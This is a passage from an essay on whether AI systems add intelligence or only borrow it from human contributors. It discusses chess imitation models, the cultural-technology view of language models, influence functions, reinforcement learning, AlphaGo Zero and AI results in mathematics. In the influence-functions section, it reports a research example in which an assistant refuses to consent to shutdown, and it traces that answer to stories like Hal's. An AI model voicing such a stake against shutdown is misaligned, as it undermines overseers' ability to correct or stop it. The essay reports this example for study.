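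Google's Co-Scientist relies more heavily on search. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system's agents generate hypotheses, debate them, rank them in tournaments and revise the best ones. The hypotheses' ratings kept rising as the system spent more time on a problem. Those ratings came from the system's own tournaments, so they should be treated with caution, but human experts also preferred its hypotheses to those of other systems in a blind comparison on 11 research problems. If the improvement is real, it shows, like the factoring example, that further work can get more out of the same material.

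In one test, researchers asked Co-Scientist how certain pieces of DNA end up in many species of bacteria. They had already found an answer but had not yet published it. Co-Scientist proposed that these pieces interact with the tails of many different phages (viruses that infect bacteria), which lets them reach more hosts. This matched the researchers' finding. Co-Scientist could not have copied it from their unpublished paper, but much of the information it needed may already have been in print, and the researchers had already found a good question. Experts also took part in its other tests. In one, they helped to select drugs that then killed leukaemia cells in the laboratory.

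### Imitators that beat their teachers

A system that has only learned to imitate its contributors can also outperform them. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on the moves of human chess games from the website Lichess. Three of the models were limited to games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500, respectively. The models learned to predict the next characters in a written record of the game, without being given the rules or shown a board. The only sign of who had played well was the final result.

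When such a model plays, it assigns a probability to each possible move, and a setting called temperature determines how strongly it favours the likeliest one. At temperature *τ*, a move with probability *pᵢ* gets the new probability

$$\frac{p_i^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/\tau}}$$

Suppose 40 per cent of players would find the best move in some position, while the rest would split evenly between six different mistakes. At a temperature of 1, the model imitates them exactly and plays the best move 40 per cent of the time. At 0.75 it does so about 51 per cent of the time, and at 0.001 practically always. A low temperature therefore works much like a majority vote. (More exactly, the most popular move wins, even if fewer than half the players would choose it.)

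At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at about 1500. The first model was about 500 points stronger than the best players it was trained on, and a player with that advantage can expect to score around 95 per cent. Zhang and colleagues also proved that, under simplifying assumptions, a model that exactly imitates the players it was trained on cannot do better than the best of them, because its results are an average of theirs.

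Most of the gain came from a few positions. On average, the low temperature raised the model's chance of winning by only about two percentage points per move, but in some positions by more than five. Zhang and colleagues suggest that weak players often play reasonably until they make a serious mistake at a critical moment. If the players make different mistakes, a vote removes those mistakes.

The third model did not exceed its teachers' limit of 1500. Zhang and colleagues think this is because stronger players vary less in their moves, and their data supports this for common positions. A player rated 1000 may resemble a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but a 1500 player doesn't resemble a 2000 player in the same way. The two successful models also stopped at about 1500, so a model this small may instead be unable to play much above that level without seeing the board.

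Defenders of the borrowing view can treat all this as Condorcet's theorem applied to chess, where the players supply the good moves and the vote removes their mistakes. Zhang and colleagues broadly agree. They say their results are not evidence that a model can find solutions that a human expert could not, or that low temperature leads to new abstract reasoning.

But after about move 15, most positions in a chess game have never occurred before, so there are no players' moves to count. The model has to estimate what such players would do by generalising from other positions, and none of the players supplied that generalisation. Google's later programs similarly extended people's behaviour in 300 cases to a 301st.

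Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, distinguish three ways an imitator can outperform its sources. They tested each by inventing a world of people and places, then training language models on text by simulated experts who knew only some of the facts about it. Because the facts were invented, the models could not have learned them anywhere else.

In *skill denoising*, experts' errors cancel out. Abreu and colleagues found that 100 experts who each got only 20 per cent of the facts right could produce a model that got more than 80 per cent right. This is consistent with Condorcet, whose threshold of one half applies to questions with two answers. When there are many possible wrong answers and experts choose among them at random, the right answer can be the most common even though most experts get the question wrong.

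*Skill selection* means relying on whoever knows the subject. In some tests each expert knew just 1 per cent of the facts, yet with enough experts the model became almost perfectly accurate. This works only if people write more about what they know. For two experts *a* and *b*, Abreu and colleagues show that the model can beat both only if

$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[(r_a(x) - r_b(x))\,(g(a \mid x) - g(b \mid x))\right] > 0$$

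where *r*(*x*) is how well an expert does on question *x* and *g*(· | *x*) is the probability that text about *x* comes from that expert. In other words, whoever is better on a question must also tend to be the one who writes about it. If lawyers write about law and doctors about medicine, a model can learn from both. If everyone writes equally about everything and non-experts share the same misconceptions, the model learns the misconceptions. The borrowing view again has a strong answer, because some expert knew each fact, and the experts' own choice of subjects showed the model whom to follow.

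*Skill generalization* means combining facts held by different experts. One expert might know who a person's employer is, and another might know which city that employer is based in, but neither can name the city from the person alone. The model learned the individual facts almost perfectly, yet answered only 34 per cent of these two-step questions correctly. Simple shortcuts, such as guessing the most common answer of the right kind, got 20 per cent. More varied wording in the training text raised the model's score to 37 per cent. When the model first wrote down the intermediate step, here the employer's name, its score rose above 60 per cent.

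These results suggest that joining facts adds something to them, because a model that knew all the facts did not answer all the questions. Defenders of the borrowing view can still say that people supplied the premises and the worked examples from which the model learned how to answer such questions, but no contributor knew the answers.

Abreu and colleagues name a fourth possibility, skill discovery, but leave it out and do not describe it in detail. Self-taught game programs are probably an example, because they find good moves by trying them instead of imitating people who already knew them.

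## Whether language models are stores of human thought

An imitator can outperform the people it learned from and still be, in a sense, a store of what those people knew. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) defend a similar view of large AI models in general. They argue that it is a mistake to treat these models mainly as intelligent agents. They compare the models with cultural technologies such as writing and print, which changed how people pass on what they know, and with social technologies such as markets and bureaucracies, which coordinate what people do.

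### Catalogues and markets

The argument starts with training, which fits a statistical model to an enormous body of human text and produces a summary that keeps the main patterns but loses much of the detail. People also contribute afterwards, as tens of thousands of workers rate the models' answers and users have to write prompts that draw out something useful. On this account, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is really dealing with thousands of earlier applicants, millions of other letter writers and the raters.

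People and other animals perceive a changing world, build models of it, revise those models as evidence comes in, and set themselves new goals. Farrell and colleagues argue that large AI models do none of this and "have no conception of truth and falsity", which is why they keep making things up. They also argue that more data and computing power will not turn these systems into agents. They accept that an artificial system could one day find truths for itself, since human brains do. Some robots already attempt this, but in 2025 Farrell and colleagues judged all such systems to be very far from human abilities.

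The comparison with markets goes further than the comparison with library catalogues, because a market produces something new rather than telling people where to find what others wrote. If a drought destroys a tenth of the world's coffee, the price rises, and people who never heard about the drought drink less coffee. No buyer or seller knew everything that the price reflects. Farrell and colleagues say that such summaries depend on what individuals know but also go beyond it, and they think large models might find patterns "invisible to any particular human". Their view is more moderate than the claim that all of a tool's competence is borrowed, because, like Esposito's account of algorithms, it allows for information that no contributor had. They deny that the model can find out whether the information is true, or choose what to look for.

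Farrell and Shalizi develop the comparison with markets in *AI as Social Technology*, a 2026 paper for the Knight Institute. Their main idea is coarse-graining, or representing something complicated by a few of its features. Nineteenth-century Chicago merchants sorted grain into broad grades so that buyers did not have to inspect it. Grain elevator owners could then mix just enough good grain into poor grain to reach a better grade, at the farmers' expense. Language models also discard information, and it is often hard to tell what they have lost. Any statistical model fitted for good average performance does worse in rare cases, so Farrell and Shalizi expect language models to have trouble with unusual situations and anything truly new.

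That expectation is testable, but the paper explicitly declines to test its approach against predictions of human-level AI. In an August 2025 post, quoted at length in New Savanna's *LLMs as cultural technologies* (2025), Farrell likewise compared four cultural accounts of language models to see when each was useful, not which was right. This is a reasonable way to decide what social scientists should study, but it provides no evidence about what the models can't do.

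### Intellect without intelligence

In *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions*, Shalizi (2025) explains the view with a distinction from Jacques Barzun's *The House of Intellect* (1959). For Barzun, intelligence belongs to a person and dies with them, while intellect is "intelligence stored up" in shared forms that people can hand down. His main example is the alphabet, which took a series of intelligent acts to create. Millions of people who could never have invented the alphabet have learned it, while Charlemagne, who was intelligent, never learned it.

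Shalizi thinks large models have learned nearly all the formulas, templates and stereotypes of written culture, so they offer people stored intellect rather than creative intelligence. Telling a model to act as an agent only makes it produce the sort of text that would follow a description of an agent. Shalizi thinks that worrying about models growing into uncontrollable general intelligences makes about as much sense as worrying that a library's paper card catalogue will get out of control.

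Barzun's distinction is helpful because it explains how something without intelligence can make people more capable. The catalogue is a weaker comparison, for a reason Shalizi gives in the same essay. A catalogue can't help with a book that isn't in the library, but a language model can respond sensibly to prompts that never occurred in its training text, because training also determines which contexts the model treats as similar and which differences it ignores. If a lighthouse keeper wants a letter applying to train as a dentist, the useful examples are letters by other people changing careers, not texts that mention lighthouses. Seeing which cases are alike is a large part of what people call intelligence. Librarians do this for a catalogue when they assign subject headings, whereas a language model's groupings come from training and no contributor makes them.

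Shalizi also retells a story from the beginnings of AI. By January 1956 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had written the Logic Theorist, a program for proving theorems, but their computer was on back order. Simon gathered his wife, their three children (aged nine, eleven and thirteen) and some graduate students, and gave each a card with the instructions for one part of the program or the contents of its memory. The group proved the theorems by following the cards.

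For Shalizi, the story shows how hard it can be to tell a social organisation from an information-processing system. Every working part of this computer was a person, yet the nine-year-old did not need to know any logic, because the competence was in the rules that Newell and Simon had written. So the presence of people everywhere behind a language model does not by itself show that they supply all the competence in its output, though the cultural-technology view encourages that inference.

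### Lanier's collaboration of people

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist at Microsoft who helped found the field of virtual reality, goes further and denies that AI exists. He published an essay called "There Is No A.I." in The New Yorker in April 2023. In a passage reproduced in Goforth's *Think of AI as a tool*, Lanier describes the new systems as "an innovative form of social collaboration" and compares GPT-4 to a larger Wikipedia that uses statistics to mash its contents together.

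Lanier doesn't deny that the systems can do new things. A USC Annenberg account of his view gives the example of an image generator that fits a parachute on a cat by finding "hidden correspondences in what people did". Brown University's *In visit to Brown, Jaron Lanier says people are thinking about AI* (2026) reports that he told an audience in April that AI might even lead to new scientific theories. He added that these would rest on the work of real people, and that science depends on citing such work. He also wants contributors to be paid. UCTV's *Data Dignity and the Inversion of AI* (2023) describes his proposal to explain each output by calculating how much particular inputs influenced it. TechCentral.ie reports that by July 2026 it amused him that chatbots, trained on so much writing about this idea, wrote fluent defences of it.

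Lanier has a strong case that contributors deserve more credit. But citation, his model for giving credit, distinguishes what an author added from what the author took from others. Geelen made this distinction for the cycle double cover proof, crediting part of it to Jaeger and part to OpenAI's model. Calling the whole proof a collaboration among people credits Jaeger but leaves out the model's part. "Collaboration" covers both what people supplied and the correspondences that none of them had noticed, so the word doesn't show how much of the model's competence is borrowed.

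### Finding a use for a teapot

If language models only pass on what people know, they should do badly when a problem requires something new. Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023), in *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*, tested this by comparing models with children. In one problem, someone had to draw a circle without a compass and could choose a ruler, a teapot with a round bottom or a stove. The ruler is most closely associated with a compass, but the teapot solves the problem because one can trace around its bottom. In a separate task, participants said which object went best with the compass, and the expected answer was the ruler.

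The participants were 42 children aged three to seven and 30 adults. Yiu and colleagues put each question to five language models six times, once for every order of the three options, because the order affected the answers. The percentages of expected answers were:

| | Which object goes with the tool? | Which object solves the problem? |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 84.9 | 95.7 |
| Children | 88.4 | 85.2 |
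| GPT-4 | 83.3 | 75.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 73.1 | 58.9 |
| Claude | 69.9 | 58.2 |
| FLAN-T5 | 74.8 | 45.7 |
| text-davinci-003 | 59.9 | 8.9 |

Adults did better at solving problems than at matching objects, but all five models did worse. Random guessing would get a third of the answers right, so text-davinci-003's score of 8.9 per cent suggests that familiar associations misled it.

The gap of 9.3 percentage points between GPT-4 and the children could plausibly be due to chance, since the standard errors that Yiu and colleagues report imply a standard error of about 5.3 points for the difference. The 20-point gap between GPT-4 and the adults is too large for chance to be a plausible explanation. But GPT-4 scored 17 points higher than GPT-3.5 Turbo, which makes it hard to read the results as evidence of a lasting limit on language models. The results show what models could do in 2023, several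 generations ago.

Another experiment used a machine that lights up when certain blocks, called blickets, are placed on it, either alone or in combination. The machine and the word are invented, so ordinary knowledge is little help. Four-year-olds worked out which blocks were blickets by trying them on the machine. When the researchers described the children's experiments to ChatGPT and two Google models, the models did not find the right rule.

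Two details make this result harder to interpret. Reinforcement learning programs, which learn by trial and error, also did poorly, even after training on every kind of rule the machine could follow, so the language models' failure may not have come from learning only from text. Some of the language models' answers also cited the team's published articles on blickets as their source, so the test was not entirely new to the models.

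Yiu and colleagues were sorting abilities by whether imitation is enough to learn them, not judging whether the models were intelligent. They conclude that imitation is enough for anything a model trained on text can do, and that an ability the model lacks may need contact with the world. This is sensible for their purpose, but it means that no score could show a model innovating. If a later model chose the teapot every time, the conclusion would be that people's writing contains enough information to learn that choice.

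### Tracing answers to training texts

Influence functions, a technique from statistics, offer more direct evidence of what a model draws on. They estimate how a model's output would change if a particular text appeared in its training data one more time, without retraining the model for every text, which would take far too much computation.

The simplest case is a model with only one internal number, which training sets to the average of the data. For 2, 4, 6 and 8, the average is 5. The influence function for an extra 8 has a value of 8 − 5 = 3, and dividing this by the four data points gives a predicted rise in the average of 0.75. The true rise is 0.6, to 5.6. With a thousand data points averaging 5, the predicted rise of 0.003 would be almost exactly right.

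For a language model, the influence of a text *z* on some output is

$$-\,\nabla f^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z)$$

Here *L*(*z*) is the model's error in predicting *z*, and ∇*L*(*z*) lists how much that error changes when each of the model's internal numbers changes slightly. ∇*f* lists the same for the probability of the output. The matrix *H* describes how quickly the error on the training data would rise if those numbers changed, so its inverse gives less weight to changes that would sharply raise the error on other texts. A positive result means that another copy of *z* would make the output more likely.

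Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, found an approximation to *H* that made this practical for models with up to 52 billion internal numbers. In one example, an AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down, saying it would prefer to continue existing and learning. For a model with 810 million internal numbers, the 20 most influential passages merely shared short strings of words with the exchange, including one about an Israeli government that had "no right to continue existing". For the 52-billion model, the top passages shared few words with the exchange but had a similar theme. The most influential was a scene from a novel in which a computer named Hal pleads with its crew to stay, and the next described a man close to death in a desert.

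In other examples too, larger models drew more on abstract content and less on wording. For a word problem about selling clips, an influential passage for the small model came from a legal dispute over the clips on a lift, while the top passages for the large model included solutions to other maths problems. English passages also had more influence on Korean and Turkish versions of the same exchange as the models got larger.

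Word order was a surprising exception. Grosse and colleagues made up a statement, that the first president of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff, and measured how much different sentences would help a model to complete it. A person who learned this in either order would know it in both. For the model, sentences that gave the office before the name had a strong influence, but those that gave the name first had a much weaker one, and removing the office from them made no difference.

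Grosse and colleagues found no clear cases in which the assistant had copied a whole sentence or the flow of ideas in a paragraph, except for famous quotations. For those, the top results always contained the exact passage, which shows that their method could detect copying. The influence was usually spread over a great many texts.

The shutdown example is some of the best support for the cultural-technology view. The tracing suggests that the assistant's answer came from imitating stories, although a reader could easily take it for a wish of the assistant's own. But the example also makes the model look much less like a catalogue. Using a story about a man in a desert to write the words of a computer facing shutdown is a fairly abstract kind of generalisation, and nobody had stored the result anywhere.

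The tracing is also uncertain. Grosse and colleagues could search only part of the training text, and they studied models before any later training on ratings. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), Li, Zhao and colleagues found that influence functions performed poorly in most of their tests. One reason is that a change in a model's internal numbers does not always produce a corresponding change in its behaviour. Farrell and Shalizi are more confident than this evidence allows when they write that one can trace a model's output back to individual texts and their authors. The payments Lanier wants would be hard to calculate for the same reason.

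### What predicting text can teach

One reply to the cultural-technology view is that a program may have to learn how the world works in order to predict text well. For example, people write down the numbers in a table of planetary positions, but the planets determine what those numbers are. A program could predict the next entry to some extent by spotting repetitions, but it would do better if it worked out how planets move. Johannes Kepler did something similar when he used Tycho Brahe's records to discover that Mars moves in an ellipse. People credit Kepler with the discovery, although the information was already in Brahe's records.

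Ordinary writing can also contain facts that its authors never put together, as Swanson's fish-oil proposal showed. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) mentions that even a simple word embedding, which represents each word as numbers based on the words that often appear near it, can reveal latent knowledge about materials science.

Defenders of the cultural-technology view can answer that learning what a text implies is different from checking whether it is true. Yiu and colleagues distinguish transmission, which passes a belief on whether or not it is true, from science and perception, in which new evidence can overturn a belief. A model trained only on European books from before 1500 would mostly predict that the sun goes round the earth, and more books from the same period would not correct it. Good astronomical tables might teach it something about how the planets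 really move, but its training would still reward it for writing what writers of the period would have written, including their mistakes.

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* argues that for knowledge to build up over generations, someone must also recognise an innovation as an improvement and explain what makes it better. Doing so probably requires a causal model of the world. The planetary example doesn't rule out a language model learning a causal model, but training it only to predict text does not favour the truth over an error that most authors share.

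### Training that rewards correct answers

Later training can move a language model's output away from the distribution of human text. Shalizi says developers fit language models to reproduce that distribution, but concedes in a note that they can deliberately aim for a different one. Training on human ratings already does this to some extent, and Shalizi thinks the possibilities are huge.

A common form of reinforcement learning rewards good answers while penalising the model for moving too far from its original behaviour. Suppose the original model gives answer *y* with probability *p*(*y*), and the answer earns a reward *r*(*y*). The best compromise between the reward and the penalty gives it the new probability

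$$q(y) = \frac{p(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'} p(y')\,e^{r(y')/\beta}}$$

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Imagine a question that most people get wrong, so that a model trained on their writing gives the popular wrong answer 90 per cent of the time and the right one 10 per cent of the time. Let the right answer earn a reward of 1 and the wrong one 0, with β = 0.25. The right answer's weight becomes 0.1 × *e*⁴, or about 5.46, while the wrong answer's weight stays at 0.9. The model now gives the right answer about 86 per cent of the time, even though most people still get it wrong.

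Farrell and colleagues treat ratings as one more thing that people supply. That is fair when a worker rates an answer, but less so when a program checks a calculation or a proof, since the program can rate an answer that no person has rated. In their defense, the formula only reweights answers the model might already have given, because an answer with a probability of zero stays at zero. But a long answer can consist of ordinary steps in an order that nobody has written down. How far such training can go is a question for experiments, and models' proofs of open conjectures are better evidence than the formula.

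Yiu and colleagues exempted reinforcement learning from their description of language models. They said it resembles truth-seeking because the system acts and learns from the result. They found the programs of 2023 very limited, but developers have since made this kind of training a standard part of building language models. The cultural-technology view therefore fits the stage in which a model learns from human text much better than it fits reinforcement learning. Farrell and colleagues note that even models that reason step by step usually start from a conversation with a user. But a doctor usually starts from a conversation with a patient, and we still credit the doctor with the diagnosis.

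### Whether denying machine intelligence is a habit

In *The AI effect today*, Krašovec (2025) argues that people habitually deny that machines are intelligent. The writer Pamela McCorduck observed that whenever someone got a computer to do something like play good checkers, critics said it wasn't thinking. Krašovec finds the same pattern in reactions to AlphaGo. Before 2016, people thought machines couldn't play Go well because it took something like artistic intuition. After AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, critics described Go as a narrow puzzle with fixed rules. The scholar Kate Crawford explained AlphaGo's surprising moves as "statistical analysis at scale". Krašovec replies that one could just as well dismiss Lee's play as neurochemical activity.

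Krašovec thinks the habit arises because people experience their own intelligence as self-awareness. Calling a machine intelligent then seems to imply that it is aware, so people who are sure it isn't aware deny that it is intelligent. He proposes a definition of intelligence that doesn't require awareness: the ability to sense an environment and make autonomous decisions that suit it better than random ones would. He counts a program's training data as its environment. This definition seems too broad, since a spam filter trained on examples would probably meet it.

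Krašovec's criticism of Crawford and several other writers applies only partly to Farrell and colleagues, who do not appeal to awareness. They name the abilities they think are missing and accept that a machine could have them. They also offer a psychological explanation, that people find large systems hard to think about and so imagine agents behind markets, states and now chatbots. Krašovec also acknowledges this opposite mistake, which he calls the ELIZA effect, after a simple program from 1966 whose users became emotionally attached to it.

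People probably make both mistakes, but that does not show which side is making one here. Krašovec's charge would become much more serious if defenders of the cultural-technology view waited for each new success and then called it imitation. They can avoid this by saying in advance what results would change their minds.

### What would count against the view

No result could refute the claim that language models depend on human writing. But the view that they are stores of human thought also has testable implications, namely that they do badly in situations unlike their training text, cannot find the truth where the text is wrong, and have no goals.

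A better test of novelty would repeat the blicket experiment with a machine invented after the model's training ended and never described in public, and would let the model choose its own experiments, as the children did. If the model kept discovering unfamiliar rules and using them to make new machines work, it would be doing what Yiu and colleagues call innovation. Farrell and Shalizi's account predicts that a model's accuracy will fall as problems become less like its training text. A fall would support their account only if it were steeper than the fall for people, who also find unfamiliar problems hard.

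Researchers could test whether a model seeks truth by training it on text about an invented world, as Abreu and colleagues did. Most of the simulated authors would make the same false claim, but the text would also include measurements that contradicted it. A model that only transmits what people think would repeat the majority's claim. If it instead gave the measured answer and explained why the majority was wrong, it would be doing something that Yiu and colleagues say only truth-seeking systems do. A model might do this only after training on checked answers. That would support what Yiu and colleagues say about learning from text, but it would count against calling the finished model a cultural technology.

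Goals are harder to test, because defenders of the view set different standards. Shalizi denies that language models have goals even in the limited sense that a thermostat does, by repeatedly correcting departures from a set temperature. The agents that proved the cycle double cover theorem seem to meet that standard, since they worked towards one result and attacked flawed attempts along the way. Farrell and colleagues set a higher standard. They expect an intelligent agent to come up with new goals, and in that case people chose the problem. A system would come much closer to the higher standard if it found open questions that nobody had suggested to it and specialists agreed that they were worth answering.

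## Systems that learn from results, and the test of AI mathematics

### Go without human games

AlphaGo, the program that beat Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned from amateurs' games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without them. Silver and colleagues at DeepMind, who described the program in *Nature* in 2017, gave it the rules of Go and let it start with random moves. It played 4.9 million games against itself over three days, then won all 100 games against the version that had played Lee.

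AlphaGo Zero contains a neural network that takes a position and gives each possible move a probability *p*. The network also estimates who will win, with a number *v* between −1 (a certain loss) and 1 (a certain win). Before each move, the program looks ahead about 1,600 times, using the network to choose which lines of play to follow. This search often turns up a good move that the network underrated, so the probabilities it arrives at, π, are usually better than *p*. When the game ends, *z* records the result as 1 or −1. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

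$$(z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a$$

together with a small penalty on large internal numbers. The first term pulls the estimate towards the actual result. The second pulls the network's probability for each move *a* towards the search's. If the network gave a move 10 per cent and the search gave it 60, the network will rate similar moves more highly in future. The next search then starts from a better network and produces better moves to learn from.

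The same team soon presented AlphaZero, which used nearly the same method for chess and the Japanese game shogi as well. In a 1,000-game chess match against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs of the time, AlphaZero won 155 games and lost six.

People still wrote the rules and scoring into the program, set winning as the goal, and designed the search, the network and the training method. They also built into AlphaGo Zero the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go board makes no difference to the game. But they gave it no examples of good play and no guidance on what makes a position good.

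This is an unusually clean substitution test, since the team removed the human games altogether and the program got stronger. Silver and colleagues also trained a similar network to imitate strong human players. It predicted their moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day of starting to learn.

AlphaGo Zero's skill is a very clear case of added intelligence. A defender of the borrowed-intelligence argument can still credit its designers, as with PageRank. But they could not have beaten their own program, and they had no theory of Go comparable to the theory of authority that PageRank's designers built into its formula.

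The program also rediscovered many of the standard corner sequences that Go players had worked out over centuries, and later played some variations of its own more often than the standard ones. So a machine's work can resemble human work without having come from it. This is much harder to establish for a language model, because its training data usually includes the human work.

### Whether checked answers add ability

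In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether training on checked answers leads language models to new ways of reasoning, as self-play did in Go, or only makes them quicker to find answers they could already produce.

To find out, they compared models before and after such training by a measure called pass@*k*. A model gets *k* attempts at each problem, and the problem counts as solved if any attempt is correct. Suppose a test has ten problems. Before training, the model gets each one right on 5 per cent of its attempts. After training, it gets seven of them right 90 per cent of the time and never solves the other three. The expected percentages of problems solved are:

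| Attempts per problem | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 63 |
| 10 | 40 | 70 |
| 100 | 99 | 70 |

Training makes the model far more useful to someone who asks once, but with 24 or more attempts, the original model solves more of the test.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in every mathematics test they used. The trained models did better with one attempt, sometimes by nearly 30 percentage points, but the base models (the versions from before the training) overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about nine points ahead at 128 attempts. The trained models also tended to produce reasoning that the base models were already reasonably likely to produce.

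The base models' success doesn't seem to come mainly from lucky guesses, though the samples checked are small. Guessing was a possible explanation because the answers in AIME, an American school competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64 per cent of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning for some of the hardest problems that the models solved. The base model had solved 25 such problems in a set of school word problems, and for 24 of them at least one correct answer came with valid reasoning. The same was true of five out of six AIME problems, leaving out one unclear case.

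This is good evidence for the borrowing view, since the base models had learned mostly from human text. But it is weaker than it looks, because pass@*k* gives the base model help that the trained model needs much less. If five of 100 answers are right, picking out a right one takes about 4.3 bits of selection, which the checker supplied in the experiment. Training builds much of that selection into the model, so it can usually give a right answer without a checker. If Ashby was right that intellectual power is largely the power to select, this is a real gain in ability.

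The length of the answer also matters. Suppose a proof needs 1,000 steps, and a model takes the right step 90 per cent of the time. It completes the proof about once in 10⁴⁶ attempts, so in practice never. If training raises its accuracy per step to 99.9 per cent, it succeeds 37 per cent of the time. Training has only made a likely choice likelier at each step, but before training the model could have produced the proof only in the sense that random typing could. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and reply that their base models succeeded within 128 or 1,024 attempts. That is a fair answer for the problems they tested, but not for proofs that no base model would find in a billion attempts.

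Other researchers changed the training and reached a different conclusion. Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia reported in 2025, in *ProRL*, that much longer training on a wider range of tasks let a small model solve some puzzles that its base version failed however often it tried. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that training can take a model beyond its base version. A curriculum usually starts with easier problems and moves on to harder ones. This might help because a model that solves a problem once in a million attempts will almost never earn a reward in 1,000 attempts, so it has nothing to learn from. If easier problems first raise its chances to one in a hundred, it will earn about ten rewards in the same number of attempts.

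Yue and colleagues limited their conclusion to the methods of early 2025, and said that more training, or training in which a model acts over many turns, might do better. Their results suggest that training on checked answers can make a model more reliable without widening the range of problems it can solve, and that this was common at the time, but they don't establish a limit on the method.

### Finding proofs and translating them

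Open problems in mathematics make a better test than school competitions, because no contributor knows the answer. They show what a finished system can do, though not which stage of training is responsible. Results from the past year or so vary widely in how much they needed beyond existing human work.

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists these problems, pointed out that "open" on the site meant only that he knew of no solution. GPT-5 had found papers that already contained the answers, so it had done the filtering and people had done all the mathematics. The search was still useful, because picking one paper out of four million takes about 22 bits of information, and a paper can settle a problem without mentioning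 Erdős or using the same terms.

Translating proofs into a language a computer can check is closer to view rendering. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that in September 2026 a group of Anthropic's agents took 11 days to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and that by November they could do it in 30 hours. The company Axiom Math did the same for the classification of finite simple groups, a proof of tens of thousands of pages that nobody had fully understood. The translation exposed 96 errors in 47 published papers, all minor and correctable. As with Simon's magic square, the new form reveals something that was hard to see in the old one. But unlike redrawing a table, translating a proof this way requires filling in every step the human authors left out, and here a program filled them in.

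### A geometric problem and distant tools

The case for added intelligence became much stronger on 20 May 2026, when OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved a 1946 conjecture by Erdős about the unit distance problem. The problem is to find the largest number of pairs among *n* points in a plane that can be exactly one unit apart. A hundred points spaced one unit apart in a line give 99 such pairs, and a 10 by 10 square grid with the same spacing gives 180.

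Erdős found that shrinking a large grid gives more pairs at distance 1. In a grid with a spacing of 1, a point has only four neighbours at distance 1, but it has 16 at distance √65, because 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7². Shrinking the grid until √65 becomes 1 gives most points 16 neighbours at distance 1, so there are nearly 8*n* pairs instead of nearly 2*n*.

The Gaussian integers explain where the extra neighbours come from. These are numbers of the form *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i*² = −1, and each one corresponds to the grid point (*a*, *b*). Some ordinary primes split into two factors among them:

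$$5 = (2+i)(2-i), \qquad 13 = (3+2i)(3-2i)$$

Multiplying one factor of 5 by one factor of 13 gives a point at distance √65 from the origin. Different choices of factor give different points:

$$(2+i)(3+2i) = 4+7i, \qquad (2+i)(3-2i) = 8-i$$

Each further prime of this sort doubles the number of neighbours. It also lengthens the distance, though, so the grid has to be larger. The best this achieves is about

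$$n^{1 + C/\log\log n}$$

pairs for some constant *C*. As *n* grows, the exponent slowly falls towards 1. Erdős conjectured that nothing could do essentially better, and for nearly eighty years most mathematicians believed it.

OpenAI's model replaced the Gaussian integers with more complicated number systems, which have more symmetries and so allow more points at the same distance. For infinitely many values of *n*, it obtained at least

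$$n^{1+\delta}$$

pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, then showed that δ can be 0.014. The gain is invisible in any set of points that one could draw, since even for 10¹⁰⁰ points *n* to the power of 0.014 is only about 25. But unlike Erdős's exponent, this one doesn't fall towards 1, so the conjecture is false.

The proof uses infinite class field towers and Golod–Shafarevich theory to show that suitable number systems exist. Algebraic number theorists knew both well but hadn't expected them to have anything to do with distances in a plane. A general-purpose model made the connection when OpenAI was trying it out on a collection of Erdős problems.

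Tim Gowers, a Fields Medalist, called the result "a milestone in AI mathematics". The number theorist Arul Shankar went further, saying that current models can have "original ingenious ideas" and carry them out. When asked whether the proof had taught mathematicians something about the problem, Bloom answered with "a moderated yes", because it showed that number theory had more to offer such questions than they had suspected. OpenAI chose which reactions to publish on its site, so they are probably not a random sample. But Bloom had publicly corrected the company seven months earlier, and would not praise a literature search as a discovery. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto, quoted in Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem* (2026), called the proof the first autonomous AI result that was exciting in itself.

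The borrowing view explains where all the tools came from, and the starting point too, since the proof generalises Erdős's own construction. It doesn't so easily explain the connection between the tools and the problem. According to the combinatorialist Noga Alon, it would be fair to say that everyone working in combinatorial geometry had thought about this problem, yet nobody had applied the tools to it, though they were in print the whole time. Don Swanson made a comparable connection between fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome, but he had only to notice that two published findings fitted together, whereas the model also had to build the construction and prove that it worked. Quanta Magazine (2026) notes that mathematicians substantially improved the result within weeks. That doesn't reduce what the model had added, but it does suggest that people were well placed to use the connection once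 it had been made.

The result also bears on the claim that language models repeat what people think, whether or not it is true. Most writing on this problem since 1946 had assumed that Erdős was right. A model that only repeated the prevailing opinion would have tried to prove the conjecture, or said that it was probably true. The cycle double cover proof in July was a weaker test of this claim, because OpenAI's prompt told the model to assume that a proof existed.

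### An unfamiliar construction

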